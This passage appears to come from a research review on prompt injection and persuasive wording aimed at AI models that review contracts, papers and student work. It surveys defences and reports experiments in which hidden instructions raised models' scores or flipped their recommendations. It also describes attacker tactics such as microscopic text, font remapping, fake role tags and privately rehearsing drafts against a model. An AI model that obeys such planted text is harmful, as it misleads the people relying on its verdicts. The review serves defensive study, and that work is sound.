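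Above all, he acknowledges that nobody has measured the effect on contracts. He writes of the research he now cites, "None tested my clauses. All of them tested the mechanism." This is fair for the studies in which a false claim or an irrelevant cue changed an answer. But it overstates the support for the argument about length and position, because the research cited there shows that models lose accuracy, not that a drafter can choose the direction of the error.

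### Can a filter remove persuasive wording?

Nogacki's central point is that no filter can ban these phrases, because honest contracts use them. "Generally accepted market practice" sometimes accurately describes a clause, and "a negotiated compromise" is sometimes what the parties reached. He argues that ignoring all such language would make a model useless for ordinary documents, but that taking it into account leaves the model vulnerable.

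The argument succeeds against a filter that looks for forbidden words. The same sentence can be honest in one contract and manipulative in another, so its presence is poor evidence of bad faith, and a filter that flagged it would flag many innocent contracts. The argument also succeeds against a rule telling the model not to follow instructions in the document, because the sentence isn't an instruction.

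But a model has options besides ignoring a statement or believing it. A lawyer who reads that a limit is standard treats this as the supplier's claim, gives it little weight and looks for other evidence. Nogacki hasn't shown that a model can't do the same. A defence also doesn't have to identify the drafter's motive, because a verdict that changes with a legally irrelevant phrase is unreliable even if the drafter copied the phrase from an old template. Nogacki therefore proposes reviewing the contract with and without such wording and flagging any difference to a lawyer.

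Teaching a model to give claims the right weight is hard. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of these suggestions were correct. Instructions that made models defer less to users also made them accept less from reliable sources. A contract-review model with this fault might disregard a true statement that a later schedule had replaced a term.

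The results of Kumar and Chopra are more encouraging. In four of five families of open models, they reduced agreement with wrong sources and detected no loss of accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But those tests don't measure whether a model still accepts correction when the source is right. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a law firm using a commercial service doesn't have.

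The firm can change its instructions to the model, but these may do harm. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded descriptions of decisions while trying to keep the facts the same. The rewording changed 28.6% of the decisions made by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 50.7% when the researchers also told it to evaluate the case objectively.

### Is this anything new?

Lawyers have always drafted persuasively. A supplier's lawyer calls a limit reasonable, the customer's lawyer disagrees, and nobody regards this as an attack. Some persuasive wording is also evidence. If two experienced companies really did negotiate a clause at arm's length, a reviewer is right to give that fact some weight. A changed verdict is an error only if the added statement is irrelevant to the question or the model gives it too much weight.

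Nogacki accepts much of this. He cites research on 167 American magistrate judges who, like other people, were susceptible to framing and to irrelevant starting figures. He replies that human weaknesses are familiar and that legal procedure developed to counterbalance them, with an opposing lawyer to answer each argument. A drafter also can't rehearse on the opposing lawyer, but can privately submit hundreds of versions of a clause to a commercial model and keep the one that receives the best assessment. The contract will show no trace of this testing.

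The difference described in this reply is real, and it may apply even if persuasive wording has little special power. When Hwang and colleagues paraphrased scenarios without favouring either side, three small models changed about a fifth of their decisions. Wording that emphasised particular values changed 36% to 47%. A drafter with unlimited attempts could exploit both effects, and a version that won by chance might look entirely neutral. But the drafter would have to guess the customer's model and question, and a version chosen for its effect on one model might have no effect on another, especially if it won by chance.

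## The view that current models and careful design can contain the problem

Supporters of the third view mostly accept that some planted text will get through. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But supporters dispute that this makes document review unsafe. They argue that training can make successful attacks rare, and that the people who build a review system can limit what those attacks achieve.

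### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models were vulnerable to prompt injection because they gave text from a stranger's web page much the same authority as instructions from the application's developer. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, proposed ranking the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as a web search. A model may still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but should not obey an order to sell a car for a dollar.

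To teach the ranking, Wallace and colleagues trained a model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction. For web searches, they rewarded a second model for writing injections that confused the original one. They then added these injections to search results and treated the answer to the clean results as correct. They were stricter with tasks such as summarising and translating, reasoning that no instruction inside the text could be legitimate. In one example, the text to be translated was a command to output a function name. The model without this training output the name, while the trained model translated the command into Spanish.

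The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. It worked much better than describing the ranking in the system message, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the idea. It extends the ranking to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

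Ranking works only if each piece of text has the right label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because a model trained to respect a privileged label will give more weight to whatever text carries it. In document review, a lawyer who pastes a contract into a chat window may accidentally send it under the user's label, which gives the supplier's words the same rank as the lawyer's own. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to put the task in the system message and the outside text in a separate message, so that the model can at least tell the task from the document.

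### Training on injected examples

A related method shows the model both the right and the wrong answer to a tampered input. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) built these examples from a public collection of tasks with answers. They took a task that came with some text, such as writing a program from a description, and added an unrelated task from the collection, such as a question about dinosaurs, to the end of the text. The program was the preferred answer and the fact about dinosaurs was the rejected one. Both answers were already in the collection, so nobody had to write or label anything.

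Training then minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

Here x is the tampered input, w is the answer to the user's task and l is the answer to the planted one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss falls as training makes w more probable relative to l.

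The second half of the formula distinguishes SecAlign from StruQ, an earlier method that only made the right answer more likely. A language model can produce so many answers that raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of another. The difference mattered most against optimised strings. The strongest attacks tested, which used full access to two small open models, succeeded 89% and 97% of the time with no defence, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and the models' general usefulness didn't fall.

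The way Chen and colleagues counted successful attacks matters for contract review. They attacked 208 short tasks with a planted request to print a particular word, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply began with that word. A model that abandons a contract review to print a word has switched tasks, whereas a planted preference for a favourable review, which raised ratings in experiments by Collu and colleagues, changes only the result of the task.

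In principle, a developer could extend the method to such cases. The tampered input would be a contract with a false statement added, the preferred answer would be the verdict on the original contract, and the rejected answer would be the verdict the statement was meant to produce. But this would take much more work, because someone with legal knowledge would have to decide which added statements should change the verdict.

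### Marking untrusted text

Buyers of a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but they can change how documents are presented to it. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three methods that each combine a warning in the system message with a mark on the text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs throughout the text. Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read without a separate decoding step.

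Hines and colleagues planted an order to reply with a single keyword in 1,000 synthetic documents. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these, delimiters cut the attack's success rate from about 60% to about 30%. Hines and colleagues don't recommend delimiters, because more effective methods are also easy to implement. They also warn that an attacker who learns the system's instructions could add delimiters to the document. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, which is closer to contract review, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, but not GPT-4. These models are now old, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the rates.

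Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of marking that inserts a marker into incoming email at every eighth character. It concludes that this version works mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack, which makes the model less likely to react to them. If so, the model may not be learning much from the markers about who wrote the text. Marking must also leave the contract intelligible, so the model can still read any false claim in it.

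A simpler measure is to repeat the user's task after the untrusted text. *RAISED* (2026), a study of training agents to resist injection, calls this prompt sandwiching and notes that it needs no training but makes the context longer. A contract system could put the lawyer's question before and after the document with little overhead.

### Keeping the document from choosing actions

The defences described so far all try to change how the model responds to planted text. Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit what can happen when it is. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025.

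Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant to find the liability clause in a contract and email it to a colleague. In CaMeL, one model receives the lawyer's request but not the contract, and writes a short program to find the clause, look up the colleague's address and send the email. A second model reads the contract and returns the clause, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before sending the email, the software checks the values against fixed rules, such as one that forbids sending a confidential clause to an address taken from the contract. Planted text can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before any model read the contract.

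Commercial products use simpler checks just before the model acts. Blockchain News describes OpenAI's Safe Url, which looks for attempts to send data from a conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the data that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This protects the user even when the model has already followed the planted text.

### What the developers' figures count

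Developers now publish figures for indirect injection, which are the strongest evidence that training helps. OpenAI trains and tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026. The October results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported in Chinese by Bao (鲍) in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. OpenAI reported these as robustness scores of 97.13% and 95.80%, which the table converts into attack success rates.

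Anthropic uses a benchmark developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which involve writing code, using tools or operating a computer screen. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the maximum score. The Decoder reports the results after 15 attempts and the results for agents that use a web browser.

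| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests, August 2026 | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, October 2026 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests, October 2026 | 4.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
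| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The two companies' rates aren't comparable because the attacks and settings differ. OpenAI's own figures are also hard to compare over time. Luna's rate appears to have risen between versions, but an automated attacker can also improve between tests. TechRepublic points out that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that an attack on a real system will succeed.

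The success of attacks also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Later Claude models seem to do much better, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the external benchmark. But a model with a low average attack success rate could still be vulnerable in one setting.

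For document review, the larger problem is that most of these tests measure what agents do. Anthropic still treats prompt injection as a matter of "agentic safety" in the system card for its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows. Outside testers make a similar choice. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, sets realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and measures whether an attacker can steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. Those outcomes don't include planted text leading the model to recommend the wrong bonds, though that would be a serious failure for the investor.

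If attacks succeed 2% of the time on such a test, the share of tampered contracts that receive a wrong verdict could therefore be lower, since a contract reviewer may have no tools to hijack, or much higher, since a slanted answer looks like ordinary work. Direct evidence on judgement gives the third view some support. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that planted commands barely changed the grades that most leading models gave.

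### The contract has to inform the answer

In the earlier example, a contract guarantees 99.9% uptime on page 12, and a planted sentence on page 40 falsely reports that both sides' lawyers found no measurable commitment. A system like CaMeL can stop the contract from triggering an email, but it can't stop the planted sentence from influencing an answer about the contract, because the answer has to come from the contract's text. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this limit and doesn't claim to prevent attacks that only make an assistant summarise a document falsely.

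Recording where each value came from helps little here. It lets software distinguish an address the lawyer gave from one the supplier wrote. But the true guarantee on page 12 and the false report on page 40 are both the supplier's text, so they carry the same label, and a rule that excluded the supplier's text would exclude the whole contract.

Ranking instructions doesn't help either, because the sentence on page 40 gives no instruction.

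A developer also can't simply train the model to disregard any sentence that weakens an earlier one, because one clause of a contract can qualify another. If page 40 instead provided that the uptime figures were non-binding estimates, the answer might change. The model has to distinguish a term of the contract from a report about the contract, which takes legal judgement even when it knows who wrote the sentence.

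### How the question changes the risk

Review designers can still reduce the author's influence through the questions they ask. A request to quote every clause that states an uptime figure leaves relatively little room for persuasion. Software can confirm that each quotation appears in the contract, as LEXI does, and a lawyer can read the clause and see whether it contains a number. If the model quotes only the supposed finding by both sides' lawyers, the reviewing lawyer will see that it isn't a service-level clause.

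Checking the model's quotations works less well when the model leaves something out, because there is nothing to check. Ordinary software can add a second check for some questions. A search for percentages would find "99.9%" on page 12 whatever the model concluded from page 40. It would miss a commitment expressed in words, and there is no similar search for something like an unfair allocation of risk.

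An overall risk score gives the contract's author much more room to influence the result. The model must decide which clauses matter, how serious each one is and how to combine them, and no passage in the contract shows that 6 out of 10 was correct. A reassuring phrase that lowers the score only slightly can move the contract below the firm's threshold for a full review. A free-form summary has a similar weakness, because the model chooses what to omit.

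Many questions fall between these extremes, and the designer can often reword them to be safer. If the model is asked "Is the liability limit reasonable?", it may accept the supplier's statement that the limit is standard in the market. "Is the limit lower than twelve months' fees?" uses a standard from the customer's own policy, so the supplier's view of the market is irrelevant. A firm that needs a risk score could have the model extract such facts one at a time, then calculate the score in ordinary software using the firm's own weights. The supplier could still try to corrupt an individual fact, but general praise would not be a separate input to the score.

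A list of narrow questions finds only the problems that its author anticipated. A firm could also ask an open question about risks, which may turn up an unusual clause, and treat the answer as a set of leads for a lawyer to check, not as a verdict. Some legal questions are also hard to narrow in this way. Whether a party acted reasonably, for example, can depend on the whole agreement and on facts outside it.

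### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attackers, who design attacks around a known defence, have defeated many published defences, including trained ones such as those examined in *May I have your Attention?* (2025). Defenders reply that layering defences makes attacks harder, because a single document may have to get past the model's training, the marks on the text, a guard that screens the file and the rules on actions. Each layer can be imperfect as long as attackers rarely beat them all at once.

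How much this helps depends partly on the number of attempts. The results for Opus 4.6 show how quickly the chance of a successful attack can rise with repeated attempts. A supplier normally gets only a few attempts at the customer's system, one for each draft of the contract. Rehearsing privately on the same model only partly makes up for this, because the supplier doesn't have the customer's exact questions and safeguards. Keeping those details confidential therefore has some value, though it would be unwise to rely on it.

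Layers of defence also need to fail for different reasons. Instruction ranking, training on injected examples and marking all target text written to give the model orders, so the false report on page 40 may pass all three, and a limit on actions has no effect on it. Another defence of the same kind would barely hinder the supplier. The lawyer's question and a check of the passage the model cites would help more.

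## Do hidden instructions still change the scores that models give?

In July 2025, Zhicheng Lin identified 18 papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers on arXiv, a public website where scientists share papers before publication. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of manipulation in scholarly publishing, the instructions were often in white or microscopic text and asked for a favourable assessment or for particular content in the review. Collu and colleagues point out that Lin searched for phrases such as "positive review", so the count leaves out any instructions that used other words.

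Most of the papers in the press reports were in computer science, and their lead authors were at 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Many of the instructions were identical, which the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) takes as a sign that authors were sharing them. One author told the blog's writer that the idea came from a post on X. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has since hidden its own instructions in papers to catch reviewers who use models, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

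Authors were trying to influence reviewing models with hidden instructions. Experiments have tested whether this works, and the results range from no measurable effect to a changed recommendation for every paper.

### Experiments that found large effects

Collu and colleagues took two papers that another machine-learning conference, ICLR, had rejected, and hid in them five of the instructions that Lin had found. GPT-4o's ratings didn't measurably change. In the same test, a hidden 155-word text by other researchers did raise the ratings. Collu and colleagues suggest that its length may have confused the model.

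Their own hidden texts were much shorter and used imitation role tags. One expressed a wish, as if from the reviewer, to see the paper accepted. The other gave the model the role of a reviewer who wanted to accept it. Both raised the average rating (out of 10) on all three models:

| Model | Rejected papers tested | Unaltered | Reviewer's wish | Model's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
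| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

Each GPT-4o average comes from 1,040 reviews. When the planted text expressed the reviewer's wish, GPT-4o gave a 10 in 80% of reviews and a 9 in the rest. o3 gave the unaltered papers lower scores than GPT-4o did, but its scores rose more. Gemini's scores rose least, perhaps because the imitation tags didn't suit it. Even without planted text, a reviewer who relied on GPT-4o might have recommended accepting many of these rejected papers.

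Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, hid a sentence that praised the paper under review and recommended accepting it without revision, but didn't tell the model to do anything. They took one urology paper, made versions with flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion, and asked three small, older models to review each version 30 times under each set of conditions. The hidden sentence raised the average score on a five-point scale from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude 3 Haiku. Recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100%.

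The hidden praise also made the models worse at finding mistakes. They identified every methodological flaw in 56.3% of reviews without it and in 25.6% with it. This is evidence against treating injection and persuasion as separate problems, because the praise worked like an instruction without being one. It resembles an authority cue, but it was blunt and hidden, so we can infer little from the result about the mild, visible phrases that worry Nogacki. The result also comes from only one paper.

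In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used chatbots with several ways of planting hidden instructions. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. They also found that the instructions could reliably steer recommendations to accept, but the compliance rates do not measure how far ratings moved.

Zhao and colleagues took 1,136 papers from ICLR and F1000Research, a publishing platform that covers many sciences. They wrote 12 different instructions and placed one at random at the beginning or end of each paper. Up to 80% of these attacks succeeded against commercial models. In another test, they used access to a model's internals to alter figures in ways a person wouldn't notice, which raised scores by as much as 14.11 points. That is the total change across eight separate scores, each out of 10,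 so the average increase was less than two points per score. Both results are the attacker's best, and a typical attack had less effect.

### Smaller effects on leading models

Wanjura and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 40,000 gradings. They used 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 longer papers by professional researchers. The models graded each paper on five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The team designed the scoring so that unaltered papers would score near the middle of the scale, leaving room for grades to rise.

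They then inserted a command to award full marks whatever the paper's quality. The command was either one sentence or a long paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions, and it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Each model graded each version of each paper ten times.

Across three families of leading models, the commands raised grades by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5's grades hardly changed, and GPT-5.2's changed slightly under some conditions, both with and without reasoning before it answered. Gemini 3 Pro's grades on the longer papers rose by more than 10 percentage points when the commands were at the beginning or in the middle, but not when they were at the end. The commands raised the grades given by GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and the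 long paragraph was up to six times as effective on it as the single sentence.

The gap between models was even wider in the experiment by Li and colleagues, who hid a one-line command in 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS by remapping the font. Among papers that a model had rated below 8 without the command, the share that reached 8 or more with it was 1.8% for GPT-5.4, 67.3% for GPT-4o mini, 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models were not always more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was the newest of the 12 models, but between 63% and 71% of its low-rated papers reached 8 or more, depending on the conference. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older, small model, the share was at most 7.6%.

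*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the leading models can resist more than this familiar kind of command. The researchers tested 13 models with 15 kinds of planted text, some disguised, some presenting the review as a different task and some claiming that experts had endorsed the paper. The models scored each paper out of 35. GPT-5's scores barely changed with most kinds of planted text, while GPT-5 mini's rose by 1.84 points with one of them. The scores of some small open models rose much more. Mistral Small's rose by an average of 13.95 points under one attack, and Gemma 3's rose by 13.53 under another.

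The model's size didn't explain these differences, since Qwen3 is slightly larger than Gemma 3 but its scores never rose by more than 2.3 points. Some planted text even lowered scores. Hidden endorsements by experts lowered them by 3.95 points with Gemma 3, and appeals to general approval lowered them by 4.07 with Falcon 3. Similarly, Khurana and colleagues found that invented citations made models more likely to deny true statements. But hidden praise raised scores in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, so an author can't predict the effect of a claim of approval without testing it on the model in question.

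Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested 1,441 papers on GPT-5 mini. They told the model to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths. They also gave it a reference paper for each possible rating, chosen because all its human reviewers had agreed on that rating. The model was told to award a rating only if the new paper was at least as good as the reference. Under these scoring instructions, planted text that made a general request for a favourable review raised ratings only modestly and left the listed strengths and weaknesses largely intact. But planted text aimed at particular fields of the review form still changed both the ratings and the listed weaknesses.

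### Warning the model

A reviewer's simplest defence is to tell the model that the document may contain planted text. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested this on 180 medical manuscripts and four models. They first asked each model whether to accept or reject the manuscript. They then hid an instruction in the manuscript to recommend the opposite, and asked again. Finally, they repeated the request with an added sentence telling the model to disregard and report any recommendation it found in the manuscript.

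The hidden instruction changed 608 of the 720 recommendations, or 84.4%. With the warning it still changed 553, or 76.8%.

| Model | Changed, no warning (of 180) | Changed, with warning (of 180) | Reported the planted text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 180 | 179 | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 176 | 154 | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 149 | 150 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 103 | 70 | 98.8% |

Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning doesn't meaningfully reduce the danger, but their figures are slightly more encouraging for the attack an author would actually make, which is to ask for acceptance. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 hidden instructions asked for rejection, which an author has no reason to want. Of the 77 that asked for acceptance, 58 (75%) worked without the warning and 31 (40%) worked with it. For Claude, the number fell from 15 of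 32 to 3 of 32. The warning made little difference to the instructions asking for rejection, of which 550 worked without it and 522 with it.

The difference may arise because a model that notices tampering becomes more inclined to reject the paper, and the count treats that rejection as a success for an instruction to reject. Nobody has tested this explanation. It would fit the results for Claude, which reported nearly every planted text when warned and still changed 67 of its 148 acceptances, but not those for GPT-4, which reported none. The improvement is also uncertain with only 77 cases, and 40% would be a poor result for a defence even if accurate.

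DeepSeek's results show that noticing planted text and resisting it are different abilities. It reported the text in most manuscripts but still changed its recommendation almost every time. In the experiment by Wanjura and colleagues, by contrast, the leading models mostly resisted the command but mentioned it in only 1.4% of gradings. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, mentioned it in 0.1%. The models mentioned the single sentence more often than the long paragraph, although the paragraph was more effective.

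A reviewer therefore can't assume that a document is clean because the model flagged nothing. Asking the model directly about tampering may help, as Collu and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4 flagged 19 of 180 manuscripts unprompted and nearly all 180 when asked. But asking only detects the tampering, so the reviewer would still need to remove the hidden text before trusting the score.

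Asking for a tougher review does not work as well as a warning. Choi and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that encouraged criticism. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku still recommended acceptance every time the paper contained the hidden praise. GPT-4o mini almost never recommended acceptance, but it asked for only minor revisions to all the manuscripts, and its scores still rose.

### Why the studies disagree

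Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed fairly resistant to hidden instructions in one experiment but highly vulnerable in another. Its ratings rose by less than a point when Collu and colleagues planted a preference, but it changed 176 of 180 recommendations in Tomazini and colleagues' experiment. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o3's ratings rose by about three points in Collu and colleagues' experiment, while GPT-5.2's grades barely moved in a separate one by Wanjura and colleagues. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* concludes that robustness in one setting may not carry over to a different model, prompt or evaluation pipeline. These experiments differ in all three at once, but some researchers have varied one factor at a time.

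The wording of a hidden instruction makes a large difference. Li and colleagues tested several versions on Gemini 3 Flash and found that wording mattered more than placement or repetition. The strongest version almost completely controlled the rating. Collu and colleagues found the same difference between instructions worded as commands and as preferences on GPT-4o. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes an informal test in which a slight change of wording turned ChatGPT's review of a preprint into a strong recommendation to accept. ChatGPT also stopped raising concerns about hidden instructions.

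This makes the result for GPT-5.2 less reassuring. Wanjura and colleagues planted only commands that openly overrode the model's earlier instructions, and commands of that type had failed on GPT-4o a year before. The text planted for o3 instead expressed a preference and used imitation role tags. The two models may therefore have differed because of better training, the wording of the planted text, or both. The results of Sahoo and colleagues favour better training, since GPT-5 resisted most of a varied set of attacks. But settling the question would require testing both models on the same planted texts, and Wanjura and colleagues warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects.

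The position of the planted text also matters, but the most effective position varies between models and can't be predicted for a new one. Torrielli and colleagues found that early placement consistently had a stronger effect. Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash were most vulnerable to instructions at the end of the paper. Gemini 3 Flash raised its rating for 91% of low-rated papers when the instruction was there. A test that plants text in only one place can therefore underestimate a model's vulnerability.

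Repeating the hidden instruction helped in one experiment but not in another. Collu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mention an irrelevant theorem. When they put this request on every page instead of only the first, compliance rose from 5% to 80% for one paper and from 65% to 88% for the other. Li and colleagues repeated their command up to nine times with no consistent gain. A single copy already swayed Gemini 3 Flash, so extra copies may have had little room to increase the effect.

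How file handling affects hidden instructions is mostly conjecture. Collu, Tomazini, Torrielli and their colleagues used chatbots, as an ordinary reviewer would, and found large effects. Li and Sahoo and their colleagues used commercial models through the developers' APIs and found that the best ones resisted. If a chatbot passes on an uploaded file as part of the user's message, the planted text may gain some of the user's authority, as Wallace and colleagues' work on ranking instructions suggests. Nobody has sent the same tampered papers to the same model by both routes. In the nearest test, Collu and colleagues used ChatPDF, a service that extracts the text with its own software before passing it to an OpenAI model. Their planted refusals and signs still worked in 17 of 18 trials, so changing the extraction software is not enough by itself to stop the attack.

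A detailed rubric may protect a model by making it justify each part of a grade, but this too is largely untested. GPT-4o's average rating with the planted wish stayed between 9.66 and 9.92 under all four requests that Collu and colleagues had collected from researchers. That suggests that a request's length and detail don't matter much for a susceptible model. Wanjura and colleagues' rubric didn't protect GPT-4o mini. It might still have helped GPT-5.2, but they didn't compare it with a simple request for an overall mark.

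An attack can add little to a model's acceptance rate if the model already accepts nearly every paper. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple planted instructions could produce acceptance rates of up to 100%, but many models accepted more than 95% of papers without them. A high baseline doesn't explain why the instructions from 2025 failed on GPT-4o, however, because other planted text raised GPT-4o's ratings of the same kind of paper from about 8 to nearly 10.

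The figures from Li and colleagues also need care because they exclude papers that a model had already rated 8 or higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most papers that rating. It rated only 14.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, and the command raised 65.3% of these to 8 or more, which is about 9% of all the papers sampled from that conference. The same calculation gives 32% for NeurIPS 2022. The proportion of all papers affected with Gemini is therefore smaller than the reported rate. GPT-5.4 rated nearly every paper below 8, so its low rate applies to almost the whole sample and reflects real resistance.

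The number of trials also matters, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Collu, Choi, Wanjura and their colleagues repeated their main tests at least five times, which lets them separate the effect of the planted text from ordinary variation. Tomazini and colleagues asked each model once under each condition, so a manuscript that a model rejected by chance the first time might have been accepted the second time even without an instruction. This is a particular problem for the 77 attempts to win acceptance, since the models accepted between 82% and 98% of all manuscripts in the first round. It matters much less for the attempts to win rejection, because the models would probably have accepted those manuscripts again without an instruction.

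The same doubt applies to Li and colleagues' finding that, for most models, the command reduced the number of negative comments on about 30% to 50% of low-rated papers. The reduction was about as common for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, whose ratings seldom rose, as for some models that the command swayed easily. Some of the reduction may therefore come from having a model write a second review, rather than from the command.

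None of these experiments includes a model released after May 2026. They give good reason to expect the best models to ignore a crude command in a paper or an essay, but less reason to trust cheap models, which many organisations will use when they have thousands of documents to read.

### When a higher score changes a decision

An average rise in score can change almost none of the decisions or most of them, depending on how many documents lie just below the threshold.

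On the scale used by Sahoo and colleagues, a score of 11 to 15 out of 35 is a weak reject, 16 to 20 is borderline, and 21 to 25 is a weak accept. Suppose that planted text adds 2 points, which is close to the 1.84 points that one attack added to GPT-5 mini's scores. A paper that rises from 13 to 15 is still a weak reject, and one that rises from 23 to 25 is still a weak accept, but one that rises from 19 to 21 moves from borderline to weak accept. If scores are whole numbers, only papers that would have received 19 or 20 can make that move.

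If a conference's papers were spread evenly between 11 and 30, a tenth of them would have one of those two scores. If most papers were clustered around 20, the share would be much larger. If the text added 14 points, roughly what Mistral Small gained under the strongest attack, every paper that would have scored between 7 and 20 would cross the cutoff, including some that the model would otherwise have rejected outright.

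The average also doesn't show how the rise is distributed. An average of 2 points could mean that every paper gains 2, or that one paper in five gains 10 and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, papers with as few as 11 points have a one-in-five chance of crossing the threshold. If a study reports only the average, a conference can't know which of these to expect.

Wanjura and colleagues call the 2.6-point average rise on leading models negligible for most grading. It is negligible for a class average, but it could matter to an individual student. On a ten-point scale with whole marks, it could mean that about one grading in ten rises by two or three marks, or that one in four rises by one mark. In the second case, a student whose essay is one mark short of a pass would pass about a quarter of the time. If nobody checks the file, the student risks little by adding a hidden instruction.

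Job applications may be even more sensitive, because an employer often ranks candidates and interviews only the top few. When many applicants have nearly the same score, half a point can move one of them past dozens of others. An employer could have a person read every application near the cut-off, but the range of scores checked would have to be at least as wide as the rise that planted text can produce. With a susceptible model, that could be most of the scale.

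## Do irrelevant claims and framing change verdicts, and does more reasoning help?

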